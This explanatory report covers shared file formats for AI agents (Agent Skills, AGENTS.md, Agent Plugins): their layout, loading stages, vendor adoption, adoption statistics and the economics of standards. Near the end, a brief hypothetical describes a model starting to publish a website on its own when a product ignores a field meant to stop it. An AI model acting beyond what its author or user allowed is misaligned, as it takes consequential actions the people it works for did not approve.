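# Shared skill formats for AI agents and the spread of capability

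## What are portable skills and agent instruction files?

Agent Skills and AGENTS.md are file formats for giving written instructions to AI agents. Agent Skills is an open specification for packaging a procedure, such as filling in a form or reviewing a contract, as a folder of text with optional code. The AI company Anthropic created it, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since October 2026. AGENTS.md is a plain text file that sits in a software project and describes how to work on that project. Competing companies support both formats. More than 70 agent platforms had integrated Agent Skills by October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

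Someone who writes a procedure for one company's agent can therefore load the same files into a competitor's agent, or into one that runs on a model anyone can download. This saves much duplicated work, but it also leaves the author with little control over which models follow the procedure.

### Agents, harnesses and the context window

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a file system or a command line. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. When the model produces a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are all harnesses.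 *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much skills help, includes finding and loading skills among the harness's jobs.

Everything the model reads during a task has to fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The user's request shares this space with the harness's standing instructions (the system prompt), every file the agent has opened and every tool result. When the window fills up, a harness may cut or summarise the older text. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for harness developers, recommends exempting skills from this pruning, because an agent that loses its instructions midway carries on without them and shows no error.

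A developer can make a model better at a particular job in two ways. The first is to train it further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Li and colleagues point out that doing this for each domain is expensive and makes the model less general. The new weights also don't improve any other model. The second way is to leave the weights alone and give the model text to read. Text affects the model only while it is in the context window, so the harness has to supply it again in the next session. But text costs almost nothing to copy, and any language model can read it.

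That difference matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, but the instructions people write for those models are ordinary files, and no technical barrier prevents someone from opening them with a model on a private machine.

### The folder and its SKILL.md file

A skill is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks. The one file it must contain is SKILL.md. An invented skill for preparing a monthly expense report might look like this:

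```
expense-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/total_receipts.py
├── references/foreign-currency.md
├── references/mileage.md
└── assets/report-template.xlsx
```

Its SKILL.md, in shortened form, could read:

```
---
name: expense-report
description: Builds a monthly expense report from a folder
  of receipts. Use when the user asks for an expense report,
  a reimbursement claim or a total of receipts for a month.
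compatibility: Requires Python 3
---

1. Run scripts/total_receipts.py on the month's receipts.
2. If any receipt is in a foreign currency, read
   references/foreign-currency.md.
3. If there are car journeys, read references/mileage.md.
4. Enter the totals in assets/report-template.xlsx.
5. Ask the user about any hotel bill without a breakdown.
   Do not guess.
```

The block between the dashed lines is the header, which developers call frontmatter. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires it to include a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 lowercase letters, numbers or hyphens and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Authors can also add a license, a note of up to 500 characters on the environment the skill needs (`compatibility`), and free-form metadata such as a version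 number. Another optional field, `allowed-tools`, is experimental and lists tools that the skill may use without further approval.

A skill's short description matters because the model has only that and the name to go on when it selects a skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found that 98.1% had a description, but 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill. When they ran a simple word-matching search over a sample of 20,000, the right skill came up first 88.5% of the time if its description was sound and 82.6% if it was defective. The gap is modest, and it may differ in products such as Claude Code, where a language model makes the selection and may handle vague descriptions better.

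The body follows the header and contains the instructions, written in Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists). The specification doesn't restrict their form, but it recommends keeping the file under 500 lines and the instructions under 5,000 tokens, and moving longer material into separate files. Zhang and colleagues report a median body of 169 lines and 687 words for public skills, well within those limits.

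A skill's other files go in three optional subfolders. The `scripts` folder holds code the agent can run, `references` holds documents it can read when a task calls for them, and `assets` holds templates, images and data files.

The developer guide advises harnesses to load a skill even when it breaks the naming rules, such as when its name is too long or does not match the folder. They should skip it only when the description is missing or the header is unreadable. This keeps harnesses compatible with skills written for other products. The specification does not set a location for skill folders, but many developers have settled on the directory `.agents/skills/`. A harness that scans this directory will find skills that a competitor's product installed there.

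### Discovery, activation and execution

Agents load skills in stages, an arrangement known as progressive disclosure. Agent Skills divides it into discovery, activation and execution.

**Example: the October expenses**

An office manager has 20 skills on her computer, including `expense-report`. When she starts a session, the harness scans the skill folders, reads the header of each SKILL.md and adds the names and descriptions, but not yet the instructions, to the model's context. This step is called discovery. Each entry takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens, so her 20 skills take roughly 1,000 to 2,000.

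She types a request for her October expenses. It fits the description of `expense-report`, so the model has the harness open that SKILL.md. This step, called activation, loads the file's full body into the context window, where it would take up about 900 tokens at the median length. Most harnesses have no keyword trigger and leave the selection to the model, so the model can miss a skill that applies. She could avoid that risk by typing the skill's name as a command, which makes the harness insert the instructions directly.

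During execution, the model has the harness run `total_receipts.py`. The script's output, a list of amounts, adds perhaps 300 tokens to the context window, but the code is not loaded. Two of the receipts are in euros, so the model opens `foreign-currency.md`, which adds perhaps 500 tokens. The manager did not drive anywhere in October, so the model doesn't open `mileage.md`, and that file adds no tokens. The model fills in the template and asks the manager about a hotel bill that has no breakdown.

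| Stage | What enters the context window | Usual cost | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name and description of every installed skill | 50–100 tokens per skill | 1,000–2,000 tokens |
| Activation | Full body of the selected SKILL.md | Under 5,000 tokens (recommended) | About 900 tokens |
| Execution | Output of scripts, and any reference files the task needs | Varies | About 800 tokens |

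If the harness had loaded all 20 bodies at the start, they would have taken about 18,000 tokens at the median length and up to 100,000 at the recommended maximum. The saving grows with the size of the collection, and it also applies within a single skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF forms with a script that the agent can run to extract the form fields without loading the script or the PDF into its context window. Anthropic concludes that one skill can hold an effectively unlimited amount of material if the agent has a file system and can run code.

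### How AGENTS.md differs

An AGENTS.md file has none of this structure. The format's site, AGENTS.md, describes it as standard Markdown with no required fields and compares it to a README, the introductory file that software projects keep for human readers. It typically contains the commands for installing and testing the software, the preferred code style and the rules for submitting changes. A large project can have several such files in different folders. The one closest to the file being edited takes precedence, and an explicit instruction from the user overrides them all.

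The expense skill describes a procedure that would be much the same at another firm. If the office manager's employer also writes its own accounting software, an AGENTS.md file in that software's repository would describe that one project, such as which test command to run and which folders to leave alone. Most of it would be useless elsewhere, so skills are the more important format for spreading abilities between organisations. But putting general procedures in skills and project details in AGENTS.md is only a convention. A team can write a long procedure into AGENTS.md, and plenty of authors publish skills that contain the details of a single project.

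The two also load differently. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, notes that an agent reads the file on every turn, whether the task needs it or not, so each extra line adds to what the agent must process every time. By default, Codex cuts off project instructions beyond 32 KiB, which is several thousand words. Some products need a workaround to read the file. Claude Code, for example, looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, and its documentation recommends a one-line import that points to AGENTS.md. Griffiths also stresses that the file is guidance. A team can use it to ask an agent to leave a folder alone, but guaranteeing this requires other controls, such as automated checks and restricted environments.

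Another standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to outside tools and data. It did not carry procedures until November 2026, when Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, can also send skills. Shopify, for example, uses this to guide Claude through designing and updating a merchant's online store. The user installs nothing separately, and the skill changes whenever Shopify updates its server. This extension has final status in the MCP documentation, so other companies can build on it.

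### What does not travel with a skill

A skill works only through the agent that loads it. If the office manager sends her folder to a colleague who uses a different product, the colleague's agent may not have access to the drive where the receipts are, or may not have Python to run the script. The `compatibility` field can list these requirements, but it doesn't provide the access or software.

Permissions don't transfer with the skill either. Griffiths (2026) points out in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions remain specific to the host, meaning the product in which the skill runs. The `allowed-tools` field doesn't reliably solve this because support for it varies between products, so the colleague's agent may still ask before it runs any command.

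Some skills also depend on the setting they were written in. Zhang and colleagues looked for defects including the names of particular models, file paths and tool calls that work on only one platform, and commands that exist on only one operating system, such as `pbcopy`, which copies text to the clipboard on a Mac. An author can usually fix these defects.

A weak model is harder to make up for. The model has to recognise that a skill applies, follow the steps and cope with whatever the author left out. In a beginner's tutorial from Agent Skills, the skill is under 20 lines long and has the agent roll dice by running a command that generates a random number. Even so, the tutorial warns that some models may skip the command and answer on their own, and it suggests trying a different model. When Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on more demanding tasks, skills improved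 the pass rate of every one, but the gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

### Capability diffusion and its routes

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to perform a task from the models, people or organisations that have it to others. A skill can contribute to this spread in several ways, all of which could apply to the expense report skill.

The office manager might refine her procedure with a closed model and then load it into an agent that runs an open-weight one. If the second model can now prepare the report, the ability has moved between models. Cross-model transfer is the use of a skill by a model other than the one it was developed with. If she instead gives the folder to a colleague who has never prepared a claim, the ability would move between users, even if both use the same model. Her firm might also list the skill in a registry, a public catalogue where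 people can find and install skills, such as skills.sh. Another firm could then install it, which would move the ability between organisations.

One download can bring a skill to a new person and a new model at the same time. Jones's *Agent Skills*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills through an internal marketplace and use them with whichever agent they prefer, including Codex, Claude and Block's own Goose. The routes are still worth distinguishing because they face different obstacles. Transfer between models depends on whether the receiving model can follow the instructions, which a benchmark can test. A colleague may have trouble finding the skill or knowing whether to trust it. An organisation may not want to share its procedures with outsiders.

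Installing a skill spreads an ability only if the recipient can now complete a task it couldn't before, or complete one more reliably. Jones puts the number of installations through skills.sh at nearly 280 million by October 2026, but an installation only copies a folder, which may sit unused, fail because a tool is missing, or cover something the model could already do.

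## How did competing vendors come to share the same formats?

In mid-2025, a software team that used several coding agents had to write its project instructions several times. Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, Gemini CLI read GEMINI.md, the code editor Cursor used Cursor Rules, and GitHub's assistant Copilot read files in a folder named `.github`. The copies held largely the same build commands and style rules, and the team had to update every copy whenever a rule changed.

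By October 2026 most of these products shared one file for project instructions and one format for skills. Both spread in much the same way. One company wrote a format for its own product, rivals adopted it because doing so took little work, and the company then handed it to a neutral body. A later format, Agent Plugins, packages skills with connections to outside tools. Several companies, not including Anthropic, instead agreed on that format before its release.

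### AGENTS.md and the first skills

According to OpenAI (2025), which released AGENTS.md in August 2025, the format began as a way to give Codex a predictable place to find each project's instructions. An unofficial guide, agentsmd-kit's *AGENTS.md is the file every coding agent reads*, instead describes a joint effort by OpenAI, Google, Cursor and others. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI wrote the first version and the others helped finalize it.

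GitHub added support for AGENTS.md on 28 August. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) explains that the agent went on reading GitHub's two older formats, along with CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Customers therefore didn't have to rewrite anything. The decision was easy for GitHub because a harness that already loads one instruction file only has to look for another filename.

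OpenAI left most questions about AGENTS.md to the products that read it. Galstian (2026), in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, notes that the specification has no rule for a project that also contains another company's file. Products also differ in how they support AGENTS.md. KernelTalks points out that Gemini CLI and the coding tool Aider read it only after the user names it in their settings.

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 but was already using them before then. Willison (2026), a programmer who has kept a dated log of the format's progress, had found them six days earlier by asking Claude to zip a folder in its working environment. The folder contained Anthropic's instructions and dozens of scripts for handling PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, and he published them on GitHub.

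Barry Zhang of Anthropic told Willison's readers that the idea came from a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code could do general work. His team realised that a command line and a file system were all it needed. Competing coding agents had both, so Willison expected other companies to find skills easy to support.

### December 2025

The companies already had one example of a shared standard that worked. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A year later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

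On 9 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded that body as a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and Block contributed its open-source agent, goose. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined the three founders in the top tier of membership, and 41 other organisations joined at lower tiers.

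Anthropic did not contribute skills at that point and had not yet published them as a standard, but OpenAI adopted them. By 13 December Willison had found skills in both Codex and ChatGPT, though OpenAI had not announced them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* credits the discovery to the developer Elias Judin, who found folders with the same file names, metadata and layout as Anthropic's. OpenAI's instructions to Codex also described progressive disclosure.

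Anthropic opened the format on 18 December, a move that SiliconANGLE (2025) linked to the success of MCP. Anthropic published the specification on a separate website and in a separate code repository. The site initially listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code, goose and three other adopters, but not OpenAI. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation, and the Codex logo was on the site.

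OpenAI therefore copied skills before the standard was published. Publication may have made it easier for OpenAI to acknowledge the copying, but it can't have been the reason for it. Anthropic had already shown publicly how skills worked, which was almost all a competitor needed to copy them.

The specification was short enough to read in a few minutes, and Willison called it "quite heavily under-specified". For the free-form metadata field, for example, Anthropic only recommended that developers choose names unlikely to clash, and it provided no registry.

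Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, filled that gap with skills.sh in January 2026. Briefly's *Vercel Introduces Skills.sh, an Open Ecosystem for Agent Commands* describes it as a command-line tool and a place where developers can share skills. Vercel runs skills.sh, but a skill can follow the specification without being listed there. In February, OpenAI extended its own support for skills to developers who build on its models, letting them upload a skill or include one in a request.

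Agent Skills joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026, ten months after Anthropic opened the format. Jones, a vice-president of the foundation, writes that a steering committee will guide the format, with maintainers from several organisations serving as individuals. The licences, Apache 2.0 for code and CC BY 4.0 for text, let anyone reuse and change the material.

### Agent Plugins

Sharing a skill was now simple, but many skills are of little use without a tool. A skill for deploying software may need a connection to a company's servers, which MCP can supply. Each product had its own way of packaging skills and MCP connections together. Upstash, which offers coding agents a documentation service through MCP, maintained four plugins for it, one each for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot.

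Vercel proposed a common package, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it and formed its steering committee. They published version 1.0 on 24 July 2026 and announced it on 6 August, when Google joined them, as Virtualization Review's *Cloud Giants Back 'Agent Plugins' for Cross-Client AI* reports. The committee is independent of the Agentic AI Foundation. As of August, it had not applied to become one of the foundation's projects, according to Kirschner's *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026).

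An Agent Plugin is a folder. For the deployment example it might look like this:

```
deployment-assistant/
├── plugin.json              name and format version
├── skills/
│   └── deploy-service/
│       └── SKILL.md
├── mcp.json                 connection to the servers
└── com.example.client/      extras for one product
```

The locations are fixed, so a product can find each one without further settings. If the connection in `mcp.json` fails, the product should still load the skills and report the failure. The last folder belongs to a single product, and all other products ignore it.

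Version 1.0 covers only skills and MCP connections. Many products also have hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, and subagents, which can take on part of an agent's task. Kirschner explains that these don't yet behave consistently across products or have a common security model. The committee will consider a new component only when several products have a concrete need for it and their developers are ready to implement it the same way.

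The committee also left distribution, installation, permissions and checks on the publisher to each product. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) defends this choice on Google's behalf. It argues that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed business platform have different obligations to their users, so one set of rules would not suit them all.

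The developer Dax Raad opposed the format, and The Next Web quotes him calling it "a thin standard" whose useful parts would end up in extensions for particular products. Upstash's plugins partly support his view. The Codex version contains only skills, so the common format can include everything in it. But the Claude Code version adds a command and a subagent, and the Cursor version has a rule that is always active. Upstash would still have to write those parts separately, but it would no longer need four copies of the skills and the connection, and that duplication was the problem the committee set out to solve.

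### What the adoption figures count

The figures that the companies and the foundation publish measure different things.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60,000 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Open-source projects and agent frameworks that have adopted AGENTS.md, in one total | Use in private projects, or how often agents read the file |
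| More than 70 | Jones, October 2026 | Agent platforms that support Agent Skills | How many people use each platform, or how fully it supports the format |
| More than 1 million | Jones, October 2026 | Skills listed on skills.sh | Skills that companies keep private, or how many of the listed ones are any good |
| Nearly 280 million | Jones, October 2026 | Installations of skills from skills.sh | How many people installed them, or whether they used them |

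Installations can outnumber users, since a developer who installs ten skills adds ten installations, and may add ten more after buying a new laptop. The average is about 280 installations per listed skill, but a few popular skills could account for most of the total. The numbers also come from organisations with an interest in the formats' success. Vercel runs skills.sh and publishes its count, and Jones works for the foundation that now hosts Agent Skills.

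The platform count is the best evidence that competitors share the format, because each platform counted is one whose developer chose to support it. The other figures are better measures of how much people have written and downloaded.

### The holdouts

For more than a year, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the main exception to the adoption of AGENTS.md, the shared instruction file. Users requested support in August 2025, and the request had over 3,000 votes by April 2026, according to agentsmd-kit. That month, Anthropic's documentation still stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md.

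This changed on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in its release notes that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in a project with no CLAUDE.md. Five days later it extended this to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Earlier guides, including Galstian's, are out of date on this point.

CLAUDE.md still has priority over AGENTS.md in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks its working folder and every folder above it, and by default skips AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in any of them. A private file named CLAUDE.local.md has the same effect, so a developer who adds one for personal notes can stop Claude Code from reading the team's shared instructions, probably without meaning to. Users can avoid this by changing a setting so that Claude Code reads both files. The older workaround, a line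 in CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md, still works.

Anthropic wrote both standards that Agent Plugins packages, but in August 2026 it had no seat on the steering committee and nothing on the list of compatible products, as API Evangelist observed. It does not appear to have explained why. It already had its own plugin format, launched for Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* called plugins its "standard way" to share customisations and promised to develop the format further.

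Anthropic has kept to that plan. In October 2026 its *Plugins reference* described only the company's own format, which can include hooks, subagents, visual themes and other components that Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves out. Anthropic could have adopted the common format and kept these components in a folder of its own, as GitHub does with Copilot's extras.

Despite the absence, the formats are partly compatible in practice. Claude Code also looks for skills in a folder named `skills`, and it can load a plugin that lacks Anthropic's own manifest. Going by the documented rules, it should therefore find the skills in an Agent Plugins package. It would probably miss the tool connections, because it looks for them in `.mcp.json` and the common format puts them in `mcp.json`. VS Code reads both Claude's plugin format and the new one.

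The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the leading open-weight models, were not among the Agentic AI Foundation's launch members. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting Agent Plugins at launch, and all of these products come from American companies. Neither list shows whether the Chinese companies' own coding tools read SKILL.md files. The licences allow these companies to add support without joining any organization, and users can also run Chinese open-weight models in another developer's harness, such as goose.

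### Why competitors agreed

In public, the companies talk mostly about fragmentation. OpenAI warned that without shared formats, agents could develop into "incompatible silos", and said that giving AGENTS.md to the foundation ensured that no single company would control the format. Google's Richard Seroter argued that new technology needs shared standards before people adopt it widely. According to @IT's *Claudeの「Agent Skills」がMCPと同様、オープン標準に* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted Agent Skills to work on whichever AI platform the user has.

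Sharing a format also makes commercial sense for the vendors. Companies hesitate to write hundreds of procedures for a product they may replace next year, and a shared format reduces that risk. The Gartner analyst Jim Scheibmeir told CIO Dive that the industry needed wider use of the foundation's standards for more businesses to adopt agents. A larger market would benefit all the vendors, whatever their share of it.

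Some observers suspect that Anthropic wants more than a larger market. TechRadar's *Anthropic takes the fight to OpenAI with enterprise AI tools* asked whether the company was trying to dominate a layer of AI infrastructure. Anthropic did shape the format in its first year, and its own products supported skills first. But control of the format would have been the most direct means of owning that layer, and Anthropic has since passed it to a committee drawn from several organisations. The licences would also let competitors continue without Anthropic.

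The cloud companies have a plainer motive, which is to sell computing. In February 2026 Amazon released a plugin for Claude Code and Cursor that recommends designs for software running on Amazon's cloud, estimates the cost and writes the configuration. Google offers skills that Claude Code and Cursor can use to build and deploy agents with Google's tools. Both companies have their own coding agents, but they can also earn money when a competitor's agent sends work to their data centres. A common format lets them reach those agents without building a separate package for each.

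The companies chose not to share a marketplace for Agent Plugins. Forkast argues that this makes the company behind each product a gatekeeper that decides how developers reach its business customers. The Next Web says a standard could strengthen the few products that already have the most users. The companies have started to build this kind of control into their paid plans. Anthropic lets administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans manage skills centrally. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, business customers can install or block particular plugins and limit their staff to approved marketplaces. An employer can therefore stop a portable skill from reaching its developers through Copilot, even though the file would work there.

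## What does a common format add, if any model can already read text?

Plain-language instructions were portable before anyone wrote a specification for them. A developer who wanted Codex to follow a project's CLAUDE.md could copy the file and name the copy AGENTS.md. The text needed little or no editing, since a paragraph about test commands means the same to any model that can read it.

Standards usually matter because machines accept only the forms they were built for. A plug with the wrong pins doesn't fit the socket, and a program rejects a file it can't parse. A language model can read an unfamiliar layout, which removes much of the usual reason for a standard. The format may therefore have contributed less to the spread of skills than its adoption figures suggest.

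### The case that it adds very little

On the day Anthropic announced skills, Willison (2025) pointed out in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* that people could use them with other models. A user could point Codex or Gemini CLI at a skills folder and ask it to read `pdf/SKILL.md` and then create a PDF, and it would work even though neither product had built-in support for skills. Anthropic opened the format two months later. Willison also mentioned critics who found skills too simple to count as a feature. An AGENTS.md file could already contain a line telling the agent to read PDF.md before making a PDF.

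A harness needs little to support skills properly. According to the Agent Skills guide for developers, an agent can activate a skill with its ordinary file-reading tool. In *@SKILLS*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) rely even more on the model. They wrote an instruction file that explains how to fetch, save and trigger skills under their own protocol, and any agent that can read files, run commands and fetch web addresses can follow it. If an agent can manage skills by following a text file, its developer has to build almost nothing. Most of the researchers work for SylphAI, which makes a coding agent, so they have a product to promote.

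Rivals also copy each other's designs when no standard exists. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Codex had adopted the names of Claude Code's hooks almost word for word, and the open-source harness OpenHands could read Claude Code's plugin format. No neutral body maintains the hook names or the plugin format. OpenCode, also open source, searches Claude Code's skills folder, so a skill installed for Claude Code works there unchanged. Rivals would probably have copied skills even without a published specification, especially as OpenAI had done so before there was one.

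### What automatic support adds

All this establishes that a user who knows about a skill can move it. Many users don't know which skills exist.

Suppose the office manager's firm installs her `expense-report` skill on every computer, and a new colleague who has never heard of it asks his agent for an October expense report. A harness that supports the format scans the installed skills at the start of the session and puts their descriptions in the model's context, so the model can find the procedure by itself. Without that support, he would have to know about the file and ask for it. Willison considers this scan the detail that makes skills more than "just a bunch of files on disk". The firm could write a similar catalogue into AGENTS.md by hand, but someone would have to update it whenever a skill changed.

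Discovery may work less well as the catalogue grows. Yin and colleagues argue that an agent can choose reliably only when fewer than 100 skills are installed, because every description competes for the model's attention. They inferred this limit from research on long prompts and did not measure it. Space in the context window is less of a problem. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 research procedures whose descriptions total 14,246 tokens, or 7.1% of a 200,000-token context window. They still recommend installing only the skills a project needs.

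A standard also makes installation easier to automate. The command-line tool documented in Vercel's *skills* can install a skill for 72 agents. It detects which of them are on the computer, stores one copy of the skill and links each agent's folder to it. Yin and colleagues estimate that each manual installation takes two to four commands or clicks per agent, and the user has to repeat them on every machine. The 72 agents include Moonshot's Kimi Code CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, so the format reaches coding tools from Chinese companies that also release open-weight models.

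A common format appeals to skill authors because it gives them a larger audience. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues found 958 skills from 21 major service providers, including 138 from Amazon Web Services and 92 from Google. Many of them teach an agent to use the provider's own commands, so the provider doesn't have to build a separate integration for each agent. Some duplication remains. Stripe, a payments company, publishes the same six skills in a separate directory for each of several agents.

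Other developers can also build products that rely on skills being there. *Library Agent Skills*, a proposal by tiangolo, who created the Python library FastAPI, would have code libraries include skills in their packages. An agent working on a project could then find instructions for using FastAPI inside the installed copy, without the programmer having to install a skill. This depends on a predictable file name and location, because the library's author can't know which agent will look for the skill.

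### The packaging arithmetic

The usual argument for a standard is that it saves repeated work. If 1,000 skills have to work on 70 platforms and each platform has its own format, authors must prepare 1,000 × 70 = 70,000 packages. With a common format, authors write each skill once and each platform adds support once, which makes 1,000 + 70 = 1,070 pieces of work.

This counts a renamed file and a week of programming as one piece of work each. The table below converts them into hours, assuming a platform needs 40 hours to add support for the common format.

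| Time to package one skill for one platform | Total without a standard | Total with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,167 hours | 2,817 hours |
| 1 hour | 70,000 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 8 hours | 560,000 hours | 10,800 hours |

At one minute per package, the standard takes more time than it saves, and it would break even at about 2,400 skills. In July 2026 Yin and colleagues counted 56,804 skill folders in public repositories, so the total saving is now large even if many of those are duplicates. It is larger still if the platforms would otherwise have spent the 40 hours on their own formats. But the saving for any one author is small. Someone with a single skill avoids 69 minutes of work, most of which an agent could probably do.

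Without the standard, most authors would have prepared packages for only the three or four platforms with the most users, rather than all 70. The standard saves them some time on those platforms but doesn't bring them new users there. It also makes their skills available on the other platforms, where it saves no time because they would never have done the work. This wider availability matters more for the spread of abilities, and the figure of 70,000 doesn't measure it.

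Updates strengthen the case for a common format. Kassis and colleagues count 100 releases of their library in 311 days, and its documentation names six supported products. If each release changed ten skills and each product had its own format, the maintainers would have had to make five extra versions of every changed skill, or 5,000 in all. At a minute each, that would have taken about 83 hours. A conversion script could do it faster, but someone would have to maintain it.

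Even with a common format, the 1,000 skills and 70 platforms form 70,000 combinations to test, and any of them might fail. For the science library, 163 skills and six products make 978 combinations. Kassis and colleagues did not test them and describe portability across products as "intended, not tested". A common format therefore lets an author publish a skill on platforms she has never tried, where users find out whether it works.

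### When a standard speeds adoption

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled products that become more useful as more people use them. A buyer values such a product at r + v(y), where r is its basic worth to that buyer and v(y) is the extra value from an expected network of y users. That network includes every firm's customers if the products are compatible, but only one firm's customers if they are not.

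A common format gives an agent platform access to skills that other people write, which is part of the value it adds. A new harness with 10,000 users would attract few authors if their work ran nowhere else. With a common format, it can launch with skills already written for Claude Code or Codex. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, while firms with large ones tend to oppose it even when it would raise total welfare. A common format for skills should therefore help small and new harnesses most.

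Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) explains why an industry might fail to move to a better standard. In their model, each firm would switch if it were sure the others would follow, but firms that don't know each other's preferences may all wait. They call this excess inertia. Communication between the firms can reduce it, and a standards body gives them a way to communicate.

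A standard should speed adoption most where a format is hard to support and has little value unless rivals support it too. Neither was true of skills. A harness could read SKILL.md files and keep its own format, much as GitHub's Copilot went on reading older instruction files after it added AGENTS.md. It could also use existing skills, whatever its competitors did. At least the large vendors would therefore probably have adopted the format for the text of a skill without a standard.

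Packages that combine skills with tool connections make a stronger case for a standard, because a conventional program reads the connection settings and can't interpret an entry it wasn't written to handle. Gules's *Agent Plugins Explained* gives the example of Upstash, whose documentation service needs to know who is connecting. Some of Upstash's older plugins contain a placeholder, and the client replaces it with the user's secret key from the computer's settings and sends the key to the server. Under the Agent Plugins standard, the client would send the placeholder unchanged. The standard also forbids putting a real key in the package. Upstash therefore has users of the common version log in through a browser, which does not work in clients that lack this login method.

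Better tools can also reduce the pressure to agree on a standard. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992), Farrell and Saloner showed that converters between incompatible technologies can leave a market worse off, partly because they make it easier to stay with a minority technology. Vercel's installer translates between folder locations, which makes it useful but also gives harness makers less reason to settle on one folder.

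### How far the standard reaches in practice

Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support skills. The exceptions are Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness whose core is about 100 lines of code. All nine use a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a header, but only six accept the shared location `.agents/skills/` for that folder.

Yin and colleagues examined the list of agents in Vercel's installer, which had grown to 75 by August 2026. The agents used 54 different locations within a project for the same kind of file. Nineteen shared `.agents/skills/`, and the other 56 used 53 locations between them.

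These figures probably overstate the fragmentation, because they record where the installer puts a skill, and an agent may also look elsewhere. Vercel lists separate folders for Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, Pi and OpenClaw, but according to Barbaste and colleagues, all four also read the shared folder. At least 23 of the 75 agents therefore read it.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle a skill once they find it. Eight of the nine load only its name and description at first, while OpenClaw loads the full text of every skill that can run on the computer. Claude Code can wait to offer a skill until the model opens files of a certain type. Codex can install tool connections that a skill lists as requirements. The same folder may therefore take up more context in one product and need more manual setup in another.

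Vercel's documentation compares 18 agents on four features:

| Feature | What it does | Agents that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | Finds and loads a SKILL.md file | 18 |
| `allowed-tools` | Lets the skill use listed tools without further approval | 16 |
| Hooks | Runs commands automatically at set points | 3 |
| `context: fork` | Runs the skill in a separate agent | 1 (Claude Code) |

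Of these, only basic skills and `allowed-tools` are in the specification. Individual companies introduced the others as extensions, and other products ignore such fields or show a warning, according to *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a reference page by the developer martinp7r.

A skill can behave differently in a product that ignores one of its fields. Suppose an author writes a skill that publishes a website and sets `disable-model-invocation`, a Claude Code field that prevents the model from starting the skill on its own. In a product that ignores the field, the model could start publishing because the task seemed to call for it. To the user, the skill would appear to have loaded normally. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi also honours the field, so an author can't assume that an extension works only in the product that introduced it.

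In the science library, 100 of the 163 skills rely on `allowed-tools`, an optional field that some products ignore, and 94 of those request a command line. The other 63 may need tools too, but they don't declare any.

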